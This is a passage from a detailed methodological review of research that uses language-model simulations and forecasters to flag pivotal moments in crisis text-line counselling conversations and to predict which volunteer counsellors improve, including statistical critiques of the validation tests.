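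Conversely, a counsellor can't learn from a high score what to write, or even whether the usual reply is a good one. The example with nine forecasts of .96 and one of .36 has a variance of .0324, and so does a set with nine forecasts of .04 and one of .64. A flag based only on the score would look the same in both cases, but in the first the counsellor needs to find an unusual reply, while in the second the usual reply is fine and there is one mistake to avoid.

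The software has the ten replies and a forecast for each, which is more than it reports. It could show the counsellor the reply with the lowest forecast, but it would then be suggesting replies rather than just flagging moments, and the forecaster's bias towards keeping people talking would influence what the counsellor writes.

### How realistic are the simulated replies?

Nguyen and colleagues published one full set of ten simulated replies. The texter's message isn't shown, but it seems to be about an adult who told, or might tell, the texter's parents something. In the real reply, also paraphrased, the counsellor explained that the adult had been obliged to tell them and had done so out of concern. Several simulated replies address the same worry. Some acknowledge the fear of speaking openly, one urges the texter to take the risk, and one asks whether the adult would pass on thoughts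 of suicide. Among the weaker replies, one apologises for not understanding the last message, and another suggests that the hospital would be best for someone who evidently doesn't want to go. The ten replies are also inconsistent about whether the adult is a teacher or a counsellor.

The simulated replies can distort the score in either direction. If the simulator makes blunders that trained counsellors wouldn't make, the forecaster may give those replies much worse forecasts, and a routine moment will look pivotal. If the simulator keeps producing the same few kinds of reply, the score will miss pivotal moments. The researchers acknowledge that the simulations are imperfect and may not cover everything a counsellor could say, but they don't measure the size of either problem.

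Simulated replies may cover too narrow a range. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of counselling dialogues, some between people and some that language models had written in part or in full. Its main human reference was ESConv, a collection of 1,300 online chats with trained peer supporters. In ESConv, 20% of the supporters' turns offered reassurance, 24% asked a question, and 12% disclosed something about the supporter. In 1,200 dialogues that models wrote in a single pass each, 50% of the supporters' turns offered reassurance, 14% asked a question, and about 2% disclosed something about the supporter.

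Asking for a more balanced mix of support hardly helped. The researchers generated 100 dialogues with the original instructions and 100 with instructions rewritten to request that balance. On a scale where 1 means that every kind of support is equally common, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.89 in the human chats. Instructions changed the broad shape of a dialogue, such as how early the person began to recover, but had much less effect on how each turn depends on the one before. Trying three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not fix this.

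*Empath*, an earlier paper by the same group, reported a similar finding in a setting closer to the Cornell one. It compared synthetic dialogues with real Crisis Text Line conversations about grief. The overall emotional trends had some similarities, but the finer patterns differed.

These results apply only partly to the Cornell simulator. It was fine-tuned on thousands of real conversations from the service, whereas Gong and colleagues, in their own tests, used models that worked from written instructions. It also writes one message at a time in an otherwise real conversation, so its mistakes can't build up over 40 turns, and it never has to play the texter. Much of the gap that Gong and colleagues found lies in how simulated patients react to what the counsellor has just said, and the Cornell method leaves that reaction out. The drawback is that the forecaster must judge each reply without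 seeing how the texter would take it.

Some narrowness in the simulated replies would be realistic. In *Empath*, a small language model labelled the emotion in each message, and it labelled 46% of the volunteers' messages "hopeful". A simulator that often sounded hopeful would be imitating them correctly.

The human data also suggest that most moments should score low. In ESConv, the kind of support a peer supporter gave accounted for only 1.9% of the variation in how the other person's distress changed by their next message. In the grief conversations, texters followed a negative message with another negative one 84% of the time. Eight categories of support describe what people write only crudely, and distress in the next message is a different outcome from leaving the conversation. Even so, it would be hard to reconcile these figures with a system that rated a large share of moments as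 highly pivotal.

Researchers could test the simulator directly by comparing its replies with real ones. Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2026 study of how counsellors improve, searched past conversations for pairs of similar moments by comparing the texter's last two messages. Researchers could use the same search to collect ten real replies to closely similar messages, then run the forecaster on them and check whether the forecasts spread as widely as they do for ten simulated replies. The match would never be exact, because each real reply belongs to a conversation with its own history, but a large and consistent difference would suggest that the simulator is inaccurate.

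### Running it live

A live version has to finish scoring a moment before the counsellor replies. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their experiments on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card with 48 GB of memory, but they don't report how long it took to score one moment.

Scoring a moment should take roughly two or three seconds. At the usual precision, the simulator occupies about 16 GB, which the card can read from its memory in about 21 milliseconds. It has to do this once per token, but it can extend all ten replies at the same time, so 60 tokens take at least 1.3 seconds. Reading the conversation first and then running the much smaller forecaster ten times should add well under a second, and ordinary overheads account for the rest. Counsellors in the study took more than a minute and a half on average to reply, so the score would normally be ready before they had written much. If the texter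 sent another message in the meantime, the software would have to start again.

The computing load for a whole service also looks manageable. Crisis Text Line's 4,100 conversations a day, with about 14 texter messages each, would produce about 57,000 moments to score. At three seconds per moment, that is 48 hours of computing a day, which would require two such cards running around the clock, plus spare capacity for busy evenings. Generating 100 replies instead of ten would take less than ten times as long, because the replies share the slow step of reading the model from memory. The study's small sample is therefore a weakness that a service could realistically correct.

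The forecaster's input limit needs more work. RoBERTa-large accepts only 512 tokens, a little under 400 words. An average conversation of 28 messages with 22 words each exceeds 600 words, so by the later stages the forecaster receives only part of the text. If the beginning is cut, the input may no longer include what the texter first asked for help with. Newer classifiers accept much longer texts, and the released code lets users replace either model.

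### The public demonstration

Nobody outside the project can rerun the crisis analysis, because the conversations are private. The researchers released their code, with a demonstration on public data, as part of *ConvoKit*, an open-source toolkit for analysing conversations. The demonstration forecasts personal attacks, the same task as in Tran and colleagues' benchmark, using a dataset of 6,842 conversations and 42,964 comments from Reddit's Change My View.

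Nguyen and colleagues print the scores for two threads that each ended with a comment moderators removed as rude or hostile. In one, a dispute about whether office air conditioning is sexist, the six scores are .0076, .00005, .0375, .1164, .0453 and .0362. The score peaks after a fairly calm comment in which one user disagrees and repeats that dress codes harm men. A score of .1164 corresponds to a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so the forecaster predicted that some replies would calm the thread and others would inflame it. The comment contains no insult, and a detector of angry language would probably have missed it.

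The other thread is a quarrel over what "valid" means in logic. Its scores are .0040, .0866, .0006 and .0002. The score peaks when one user tells the other to look the word up, and is close to zero by the last comment before the hostile one. We can't tell why without the forecasts themselves. The forecaster may by then have put the probability of an attack near one, or it may have wrongly put it near zero. Displaying the average forecast next to the pivotal scores would help readers distinguish these cases.

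Two threads are enough to illustrate the method but not to test it, and the researchers present them as an initial exploration. They also point out that Reddit is a harder setting. The range of possible next messages is wider than for a counsellor following a protocol, and in a thread with several people, it's uncertain who will write next.

The public data would still allow tests that privacy rules make difficult on crisis conversations. In the most basic test, researchers would score the same threads twice, with a new set of ten replies each time, and count how many moments in the top tenth stay there. If the estimate of sampling error above is about right, a fair number would not. Researchers could then increase the number of replies until the top tenth stayed about the same from one scoring to the next, and use that number for the crisis data.

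## Testing the score against what counsellors did

Developers usually test a classifier by comparing its output with human labels. Nobody has labelled the pivotal moments in crisis conversations, and doing so would be hard because a transcript doesn't show what would have happened after a different reply. An experienced counsellor could make an informed guess, but few people have that experience, and privacy rules keep most of them from seeing the data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested the score indirectly. If the score finds moments that matter, counsellors should take more care over their replies at those moments, and the forecast should change more afterwards.

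They ran the tests on 1,000 past conversations, half successes and half failures, which they had prepared in the same way as the forecaster's training data. Most tests compare the top tenth of moments by pivotal score with the bottom tenth. With about ten texter messages per conversation, each group would contain roughly 1,000 moments.

### Response time

Counsellors took 102.03 seconds on average to reply at high-scoring moments and 94.53 seconds at low-scoring ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (7.5 seconds, or about 8%; p = 0.001). The gap was 18 seconds at the 75th percentile, the time within which counsellors sent three quarters of their replies, so it must have been smaller than average elsewhere.

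The gap is also too small to reveal much about any single reply. The paper doesn't give the spread of reply times, but if they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one minute, a random high-scoring moment would have a slower reply than a random low-scoring one only about 54% of the time.

For Range, the baseline that measures how much the simulated replies differ from each other, the average reply times were 90.35 and 88.36 seconds, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.266). Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the forecaster is useful. It is some evidence, but they don't report a test of whether the 7.5-second difference for the pivotal score is reliably larger than the two-second difference for Range. Moments with low pivotal scores also got slower replies, on average, than moments at either end of Range. Without figures for the middle 80% of moments,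 we can't tell whether reply time rises steadily with the pivotal score.

The researchers tested the most obvious alternative explanation, that counsellors wrote more at high-scoring moments, and found no significant difference in reply length (p = 0.17). They don't report the same check for the length of the messages counsellors had to read. Some of the paper's high-scoring examples are disclosures of two or three clauses, while one low-scoring example is a three-word message meaning yes. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, 30 extra words would account for the whole gap. An average message is shorter than 30 words, so reading time probably explains only part of the gap.

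Counsellors with several chats open are slower in all of them. This would only add noise if it happened equally often at high-scoring and low-scoring moments, but it may not. Busy hours bring more parallel chats and may also bring texters with different problems, which could affect the scores. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020), an earlier study of the same service, found that counsellors' speed, texters' issues and the share of conversations that closed properly all varied with the time of day. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring moments from the same counsellor on the same shift would remove most of this problem.

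A counsellor may also have paused to ask a supervisor for advice. If counsellors did this more often at high-scoring moments, that would support the score, because it would mean they had noticed the moment was difficult. But they probably ask most often when a texter seems to be in danger, and the score doesn't measure danger. One of the low-scoring messages in the paper appears to describe a plan for suicide. Consultations about messages like that would make the gap smaller.

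Even if the extra seconds were all spent thinking about the reply, they wouldn't show that the moment mattered. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, warn against inferring what was going on in someone's mind from how long they took to decide. In one of their experiments, 25 people made 70 choices each between a selfish and a generous way to divide money. The selfish choices were faster, at 2.8 seconds against 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other. The experiment contained more choices in which the selfish option was clearly more attractive, so the faster times weren't evidence that selfishness is instinctive. People were slowest when the two options seemed about equally good.

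Response time is an imperfect test of the pivotal score because a reply can take long to write without mattering much. A counsellor might spend two minutes choosing between two kind sentences that would have the same effect, and the score at that moment should be low. Quick replies can also be important. If a texter suddenly writes that they are leaving, the counsellor might know at once what to ask and send a reply within 20 seconds that could matter a great deal.

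Chess studies offer mixed evidence on whether people think longer about the choices that matter more. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, studied a variant of the game that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Players' average thinking time rose with a measure of difficulty that is highest when a chess engine rates the best two moves as nearly equal. However, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games and found that players thought longer where more thought would improve their move. They estimated this benefit by comparing the move an engine chose after a shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. Time can therefore be a reasonable guide to where more thought helps, but some important choices need little thought. When a player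 can recapture a queen, for example, the possible moves lead to very different results, yet the right one is obvious.

Russek and colleagues could also rely on an engine that plays far better than people do, and no such engine exists for crisis counselling. They found that stronger players were better than weaker ones at spending more time where thinking helped more, and it would be easy to look for a similar pattern among counsellors. If the pivotal score identifies moments that deserve thought, the 7.5-second gap might be wider among counsellors whose conversations tend to end well, but nobody has published that comparison.

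### Trajectory change

The second test looks at what happened after the counsellor replied. Nguyen and colleagues define the change at moment k as

RI_k = P(disengagement | u_1 … u_k) − P(disengagement | u_1 … u_{k+2})

where message k is from the texter, k+1 is the counsellor's actual reply and k+2 is the texter's answer. They call this retrospective improvement. If the forecast probability of disengagement falls from .60 to .45, the change is +.15, and if it rises to .75, the change is −.15. The researchers wait for the texter's answer so that both forecasts come from text that ends with a texter's message. A forecaster might otherwise react to the mere fact that the counsellor had written last. (In their 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues reverse the sign of this measure to find downturns.)

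The forecast hardly moved after low-scoring moments but moved much further, in both directions, after high-scoring ones. The two distributions differed significantly (p < 0.0001). Range showed no such difference. This is a success for the simulator, because the pivotal score uses only invented replies yet predicts how far the forecast will move after a real reply and a real answer.

The main weakness of this test is that the same forecaster produces both the score and the change. Suppose it overreacts to some unimportant feature of wording in conversations about school. Its forecasts for the ten simulated replies would be spread out, which would raise the score, and its forecast would also jump after the real exchange. The two measures would agree even if the texter's intentions had never changed. Forecasts near .50 also tend to move more than those near 0 or 1, and because this affects both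 measures alike, it too would make them agree. A stronger test would calculate the score with one forecaster and the change with another, trained on different conversations. The test would be stronger still if the second forecaster predicted a different outcome, such as the 1-to-5 rating of how well a conversation ended.

The average change after high-scoring moments was −0.007, less than one percentage point in the wrong direction. The researchers conclude that improvement and deterioration are equally likely at these moments, and that the conversation really can go either way. An average near zero doesn't quite establish this, because many small improvements could balance a few large deteriorations. Any consistent forecaster would also produce an average near zero, because if its forecasts tended to rise from .50, then .50 was too low to begin with. The result is therefore a sign that the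 forecaster has no large bias at these moments, and it would be the same whether or not the counsellors' replies had any influence.

### One researcher's judgement of 20 pairs

The researchers also compared the score with human judgement. They picked conversations at random, took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring moments from each, and asked a judge which was more pivotal. Privacy rules required the judge to be one of the researchers. The judge agreed with the score on 16 of the 20 pairs.

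Someone who guessed would get 16 or more of the 20 pairs right about 0.6% of the time, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck. But with only 20 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The judge also knew the theory behind the score and may have known what kinds of message tend to score high, and the paper doesn't mention any precautions to keep this knowledge from affecting the judgments.

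The pairs were about as easy as possible, since each contained the two extremes of a conversation. If one message thanks the counsellor and the other asks what to do now, most people would pick the second without a language model's help. A flagging system would face harder choices, such as whether to flag the fourth-highest moment in a conversation. It would also have to compare moments from different conversations, which this test never did. Nguyen and colleagues describe the test as very limited in scale and scope.

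They also looked for phrases that distinguish high-scoring from low-scoring messages and then read examples. Texters at high-scoring moments often seemed unsure how to go on, asked for advice or disclosed something significant, such as a trauma or the fear of failing as a parent. Low-scoring messages early in the conversation often gave background information, while later ones included thanks, plans to see a doctor and, in conversations that ended badly, resignation.

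These patterns make sense, but some individual examples are puzzling. A parent's message about a bad anxiety attack and feeling inadequate gets a high score, while a message from someone having a panic attack at work gets a low one. The researchers suggest that counsellors handle some disclosures in much the same way, in which case the choice of reply would change little. They also point out that the score depends on the whole conversation so far. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to find an example that would count against the score.

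### How the conversations actually ended

None of the tests so far has used the way conversations actually ended, so Nguyen and colleagues compared the exchanges at high-scoring moments in successful and failed conversations. The forecast improved more often at these moments in successful conversations than in failed ones (p < 0.0001). The higher the pivotal score, the more the forecast tended to improve in the successful group and to worsen in the failed group. The researchers write that how counsellors shift the conversation at pivotal moments correlates strongly with its outcome.

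The new comparison is not circular, even though the forecaster's purpose is to predict the outcome. As the researchers point out, the pivotal score and the trajectory change are both based on expected outcomes, while the comparison uses the outcomes that actually occurred. The software had no access to those when it scored the conversations, and the researchers had removed every training conversation from the analysis. If the forecasts had moved at random, they would have had no relation to how the conversations actually ended.

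However, we should also expect this result from any informative forecaster, whether or not counsellors influence anything. The researchers don't discuss this, but it follows from the definition of calibration.

Suppose 1,000 conversations reach a moment at which the forecast probability of success is .50. By the texter's next message, the forecast has risen to .80 in half of them and fallen to .20 in the other half. If the forecasts are calibrated, 400 of the 500 that rose will succeed, and so will 100 of the 500 that fell. Now sort the same conversations by how they ended:

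| Ending | Forecast rose to .80 | Forecast fell to .20 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 successes | 400 | 100 | +.18 |
| 500 failures | 100 | 400 | −.18 |

The forecast improved in 80% of the successes and only 20% of the failures. At a moment where the forecast moves only to .55 or .45, the average change would be +.005 for successes and −.005 for failures. The gap between successes and failures is therefore larger where the forecast moves more, which is the pattern in the paper.

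The table doesn't show why the forecasts moved. For example, the outcome might depend entirely on whether the texter's little brother stays asleep, because the texter will have to put the phone down if he wakes up. If it was fairly clear by the next message whether he would wake, the forecast would move and the table would contain exactly the same numbers, even though the counsellor's reply made no difference.

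The general result takes only a few lines. Let q be the current forecast of success and Q the next one, with variance V. Calibration implies that Q has an average of q, and that when Q takes some value x, a share x of the conversations succeed. Each possible value x is therefore over-represented among the successes in proportion to x, which gives

E[Q | success] = E[Q²] / q = (q² + V) / q = q + V/q

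E[Q | failure] = E[Q(1 − Q)] / (1 − q) = (q − q² − V) / (1 − q) = q − V/(1 − q)

The expected change is +V/q in conversations that go on to succeed and −V/(1 − q) in those that go on to fail. In the example, V is .09 and q is .50, which gives the .18 in the table. V is the variance of the next forecast after a real reply and answer, so it isn't identical to the pivotal score. But the argument depends only on forecasts moving further after high-scoring moments, which they did in the trajectory test.

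Statisticians have long known versions of this result. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, trace it to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing. They illustrate it with a woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that her die is loaded to show a five slightly too often. If it is, her estimate after one throw will average 10.064%, a little closer to the truth. V/q gives the same increase. The throw gave her information about the die without causing it to be loaded, and a texter's next message can likewise inform a forecaster without causing the outcome.

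*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the result from averages to the whole distribution. For any threshold, the forecast probability of an event is at least as likely to exceed it in cases where the event later happens as it is overall. The result therefore applies both to the finding that forecasts improved more often in successful conversations and to the finding that they improved by a larger amount.

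This comparison can't show whether counsellors have influence, because the formula holds equally well whether their replies decide everything or nothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a causal link and call for controlled experiments.

The comparison could still help measure noise. If some of the forecaster's movement is a meaningless reaction to wording, it will increase V without helping to predict the ending, and the observed changes will be smaller than V/q and V/(1 − q). If half the variance were noise, the observed changes would be roughly half the size of those predictions. The researchers have the data to calculate this, which would help show how far the highest scores can be trusted.

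### Can a reply predict the ending without affecting it?

A high pivotal score doesn't necessarily reflect the influence of the counsellor's possible replies, even though the score varies with them. The forecaster learned which replies tend to come before which endings, and a reply can come before an ending without helping to cause it.

Check-in messages are a good example. Counsellors usually ask whether a texter is still there because the texter has gone quiet. If one of the ten simulated replies is a check-in, the forecaster may give it a very high probability of disengagement, and the pivotal score will rise, even though the warning sign was the silence that prompted the question. The scoring software doesn't use response times, so it may not be able to detect whether there was a silence.

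Zhang and colleagues give another example of the same problem. Counsellors write "you're welcome" after texters thank them, so the phrase will be common in conversations that go well, but that doesn't mean counsellors should use it more.

Facts about the texter that influence the counsellor's reply but are missing from the forecaster's input are a smaller problem in text than they would be on the phone. A counsellor mostly knows the texter through the messages, so a forecaster given all of them would have almost the same information. In practice, long conversations don't fit in the forecaster's input, which also leaves out the timing of messages. A good reply is also a sign of a good counsellor, who will probably write good replies for the rest of the conversation. The forecast after a good reply may therefore reflect the expected quality of later replies as much as the effect of that reply.

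### What random assignment can show

The service's random assignment of texters is close to a natural experiment. Zhang and colleagues used it to study whether counsellors' habits, such as writing long messages or using positive language, affect how conversations end. They analysed the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors.

They add, however, that assignment is random only among the counsellors on a given shift. Counsellors choose their own shifts, and texters differ by time of day. Thoughts of suicide came up in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 am, 75% of conversations closed properly, against 68% between noon and 6 pm. A counsellor who works nights will therefore seem better at keeping texters than an equally skilled one who works afternoons. This may also account for some of the 0.45 correlation between the two halves of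 a counsellor's conversations in the 2026 study, because both halves come from the counsellor's usual hours.

The researchers dealt with this by comparing counsellors only within the same shift, defined as the same six-hour block on the same day of the week over three months. They dealt with the "you're welcome" problem by measuring each counsellor's habits in half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other. A texter who is easy to please might make a counsellor sound cheerful in one conversation, but can't affect how a different texter's conversation ends.

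Several apparent effects then shrank or disappeared. Counsellors whose conversations were longer on average had seemed much better at reaching a proper close, largely because a conversation that breaks off early is short by definition. The remaining effect was not significant. Positive language was also mostly a sign of easier conversations. The effects of longer messages and of echoing the texter's words held up better, but only for texters' ratings.

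The results for proper closure matter most here, because a conversation that doesn't close properly is one the texter disengaged from. This happened in 28% of conversations in this study, nearly the same as the rate in Hong Kong. The researchers trained a model to predict, from counsellors' habits in their first 40 conversations, which of two counsellors on a shift would do better in later ones. It was right 56.6% of the time for ratings but only 50.8% for closure, where guessing would give 50%. Using counsellors' past closure rates instead raised this to just 51.6%. Counsellors may therefore have only a modest influence on whether texters leave. However, the measures of their habits are crude, and a counsellor's average could hide a few replies that determined whether a texter stayed.

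Random assignment could test the pivotal score more directly. The texter's opening message is the same whichever counsellor receives it, so its score can't depend on the counsellor's skill. Researchers could compare the disengagement rates of counsellors who had done well in earlier conversations with those of weaker counsellors on the same shifts. If the score measures how much the reply matters, the difference between the two groups should be larger for high-scoring opening messages than for low-scoring ones. The forecaster may be unreliable so early in a conversation, but the test needs no new data and puts no texter at risk.

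Zhang and colleagues note that triage and parallel chats complicate the comparison even within a shift. More importantly, the service assigns counsellors, not individual replies, so a larger difference after high-scoring openings would show that the choice of counsellor matters more in those conversations, but not that it matters at that moment. The researchers leave the effect of changing a counsellor's behaviour within a conversation to future work, and add that telling counsellors to write more might achieve nothing if long messages are only a sign of eloquence.

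To study a single moment, researchers have to change something at that moment. They can't ethically assign texters to receive worse replies, but they could show counsellors flags at a random half of high-scoring moments and compare how the conversations end. That would measure the effect of the flag, which is what a crisis service needs to know. A third group, with flags at random moments, would help separate the value of the score from the value of any reminder to slow down. If flags at high-scoring moments kept more texters in the conversation and flags at random moments did not, that would be good evidence that the score identifies moments when a counsellor's attention can change the outcome.

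## Finding turning points after a conversation, for training

Turning points are easier to find once a conversation is over. The transcript contains the counsellor's reply, the texter's answer and the end of the conversation, so the software can measure how much the forecast changed without simulating other replies. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the computation can run overnight, and a trainer can read the whole exchange before deciding whether the software flagged anything worth discussing.

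Finding a turning point after the conversation is too late to help that texter. It can only help later texters, if the counsellor learns from it. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a volunteer's first 50 conversations whether the volunteer would improve, so that a service could give extra help to those who wouldn't. Their method finds moments that went badly early on and examines what the counsellor did differently later.

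### Which counsellors improve

The study covers counsellors with at least 125 conversations, who stayed with the service for 20 months on average. The researchers averaged the 1-to-5 ratings of how each counsellor's earliest 50 and latest 50 conversations ended, and took the difference as the counsellor's improvement. Most counsellors improved, many of them only slightly, and 36% did not improve.

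Luck probably explains part of that 36%. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.26 points, so an average over 50 conversations has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25. If every counsellor had truly improved by 0.09 points, chance alone would make about 36% of them seem to stay the same or get worse. Counsellors very likely do differ in how much they improve, since changes in their replies partly indicate who improved, but one counsellor's improvement score is weak evidence about that counsellor. A volunteer who moved from afternoons to nights might also seem to improve, because conversations close properly more often at night.

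The researchers kept only the quarter of counsellors who improved most and the quarter who improved least. They paired each counsellor in the first group with one in the second who had started at almost the same level, because someone who starts low has more room to improve. This left 1,488 counsellors and 148,800 conversations. Half the counsellors were in the improved group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A real service would also have to classify the middle half, who are harder to tell apart, so its accuracy would probably be lower.

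### Finding the downturn

The first step uses each counsellor's early conversations that ended with a rating of 1 or 2. A forecaster like the one in the 2025 study then estimates the trajectory change for every reply, and the downturn is the reply followed by the largest rise in the probability of disengagement. If the forecasts after a texter's successive messages are .35, .40, .38, .62 and .66 (invented numbers), the largest rise is .24, so the downturn is the counsellor's reply between the third and fourth messages.

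Every failed conversation has a downturn under this definition, even if the forecast was high from the start and never rose by more than a point or two. Errors in the forecaster are also most likely to have affected the largest rise. Trainers would do well to ignore rises below a minimum size.

Just before downturns, texters more often ask for help, describe being overwhelmed or mention suicide than they do at random moments. Messages from texters who have already decided to leave, because they have to go or want to sleep, are more typical of other moments. This fits the idea that downturns happen while the counsellor can still change how the conversation goes. However, the phrases most strongly associated with downturns are those in which texters give their names, which suggests that many downturns come in the first few messages. The forecaster has little text to work with at that point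 and learned from nearly complete conversations, so some of these early jumps in its forecast may reflect its own limitations more than the counsellor's work.

A downturn is not necessarily a mistake, either, since the forecast may worsen after a necessary question about safety. In the grief conversations in *Empath*, texters' distress rose slightly on average after questions and after restatements of what they had said. It fell after reassurance, suggestions and information. The researchers warn against concluding that questions are ineffective, since a question can invite a texter to disclose more before they begin to feel better. Volunteers coached only on the texter's next message would learn to ask fewer questions and offer more reassurance.

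Trainers could use the simulated replies from the 2025 method, although Nguyen and colleagues did not use them in this study. A trainer could compare the forecast after the counsellor's actual reply with the forecasts after ten simulated ones. If the forecast after the actual reply is much worse than most of the others, the reply deserves a closer look. If it is about the same, and worsens only after the texter answers, the cause was more likely something the texter disclosed.

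### What the counsellor did the next time

For each downturn, the software searches the same counsellor's latest 50 conversations for the most similar moment, based on the texter's last two messages. This produces an early and a late set of replies. A language model then summarises in 150 to 200 words how the counsellor's manner changed between the two sets, without evaluating whether the change was good. A smaller model uses the summary to classify the counsellor as improved or not improved.

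In one paraphrased example, a texter had felt for a year that they couldn't meet their family's expectations, and they needed someone to talk to. The downturn was the counsellor's reply, which promised that things would get better and asked for the texter's name. In a later conversation, another texter found their family too much and felt frustrated and alone. The same counsellor thanked the texter for sharing, told them they were no longer alone and invited them to talk about anything. The summary of this counsellor's changes, which also covers other moments, describes a more encouraging tone, more validation and less detailed questioning.

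Which changes help a counsellor probably depends on where they start. This counsellor improved while asking fewer questions, but another who improved became more active in asking about the texter's situation. A third, who didn't improve, had moved from reassurance to a more questioning and distant style.

The comparison is also biased towards the later replies. The early set contains only replies after which the forecast worsened, while the software chose the late set regardless of what happened next, so even a counsellor who had learned nothing might look better in the late set. The same bias applies to improved and non-improved counsellors, so it doesn't invalidate the classification, but a trainer should be careful about praising someone based on one pair of replies.

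### Teaching the summariser what matters

A counsellor changes in many ways that don't matter, such as greeting texters with "hi" instead of "hello". To make the summaries focus on changes that distinguish improved counsellors, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. The reward for a summary was the classifier's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. If a counsellor had improved, a summary that led to scores of 1.2 for "improved" and 0.5 for "not improved" would earn 0.7, while one that led to scores of 2.0 and −0.3 would earn 2.3. The researchers trained the summariser and the classifier in turn, holding one fixed while they adjusted the other.

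The accuracies on counsellors held back for testing were as follows:

| Task | What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting past improvement | Changes from the moments where the texter's mood fell most | 54.6% |
| | Changes from random moments in failed conversations | 55.7% |
| | Changes from downturns | 59.2% |
| | Changes from downturns, after reinforcement learning | 65.1% |
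| Predicting future improvement | Average rating of the first 50 conversations | 56.7% |
| | Messages from all early conversations | 56.9% |
| | Messages from failed early conversations | 57.5% |
| | Messages at downturns | 60.3% |
| | Changes from downturns, full method | 61.9% |

Downturns were more informative than random moments, but searching for a similar later moment barely improved accuracy. Accuracy was still 58.9% when the researchers paired each downturn with a random later moment.

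Reinforcement learning brought the largest gain, but it rewarded summaries for helping the classifier, whether or not they were accurate. The two models could have learned wording that separates the groups but misdescribes the counsellor's replies, and the researchers don't report checking the summaries against the replies. Inaccurate summaries matter little if the only goal is a prediction, but a trainer would need to check them before showing them to a counsellor.

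### Predicting who will improve

To make a prediction, the software can use only the first 50 conversations. It pairs each downturn with a similar moment in a later conversation among those 50, then applies the summariser and classifier trained on long-term changes. Early changes are smaller, so the researchers lowered the score needed to predict improvement from 0.5 to 0.33. Accuracy was only 57.1% when they trained the models directly on these short-term changes, so training them on long-term changes first seems to help.

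The full method's 61.9% is clearly better than guessing. Its advantage over the simpler methods is less certain, because the test set contained only about 298 counsellors, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points. The full method classified about 13 more counsellors correctly than the best transcript baseline (57.5%), and about five more than the method using the messages at downturns. The researchers repeated the training several times and consistently beat the transcript baseline, but repeated training on the same data doesn't show whether the result would hold for different counsellors. The early average rating alone reached 56.7% even though the researchers had matched counsellors on their starting level, so small leftover differences were nearly as informative as a whole transcript.

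If 50 out of 100 counsellors were going to improve, the method would correctly identify 33 of them and 29 of the other 50, at the reported error rates. A service that offered coaching to everyone with a poor forecast would coach about 46 people, 17 of whom would have improved anyway, and would miss 21 who needed help. These errors may be acceptable for offering coaching, but not for deciding who may keep volunteering. The forecast would also come late, since counsellors take three months on average to reach 50 conversations and fewer than half go further. Nguyen and colleagues present the work as showing that the method is feasible, and call for tests across groups of counsellors and over time before any service relies on it.

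### Influential messages at a Dutch helpline

*The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) used a better measure of how people felt. Between August 2021 and January 2023, 6,903 people who chatted with 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, answered nine questions before and after their chat about feelings such as hopelessness, being trapped and the desire to live. The researchers counted a chat as improved if the total score was at all better afterwards.

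Their model converts each message into an embedding, then takes weighted averages of the embeddings, separately for the counsellor and the person seeking help. It learns how much weight to give each message. It predicted the outcome correctly in 68.3% of the test chats, compared with 57.0% for a standard language model that could read only the opening of a long chat and 62.9% for one that could read only the end.

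To find influential messages, the researchers looked at the weights and removed counsellors' messages one at a time to see how much the prediction changed. They did this only for chats that the model had classified correctly and confidently. Two psychologists from the helpline then labelled the messages that stood out. In chats without improvement, counsellors often ended the chat early and referred the person elsewhere, apologised for slow replies because they were handling several chats, or pasted standard lists of advice. In chats with improvement, they praised the person or worked with them on concrete steps.

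These findings suggest topics for training, but, as Salmi and colleagues acknowledge, an influential message may reflect something else in the chat rather than cause the outcome. When a counsellor apologises for a slow reply, for example, the harm may come from the delay rather than the apology. Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions*, found that slow response times help predict disengagement at Crisis Text Line. Salmi and colleagues' data may also be missing people who left midway, since the study included only chats with a second questionnaire.

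The method doesn't locate turning points in the strict sense either. A weighted average ignores the order of messages, so praise counts the same at the beginning of a chat as at the end. A model that took the order into account was no more accurate, at 67.2%. The Cornell method identifies a particular reply, but the Dutch outcome is closer to what a crisis service wants to achieve. A forecaster trained on the Dutch questionnaires could combine both advantages.

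### Following the texter's mood

*Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, built by researchers at Crisis Text Line, that rates the emotion in a message from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). They trained it on 5,542 social media posts and 1,549 synthetic messages in the style of texters. An older tool based on a word list gave the same high score to a message about everyone caring and a message about nobody caring. The new model scored the first 0.630 and the second 0.335.

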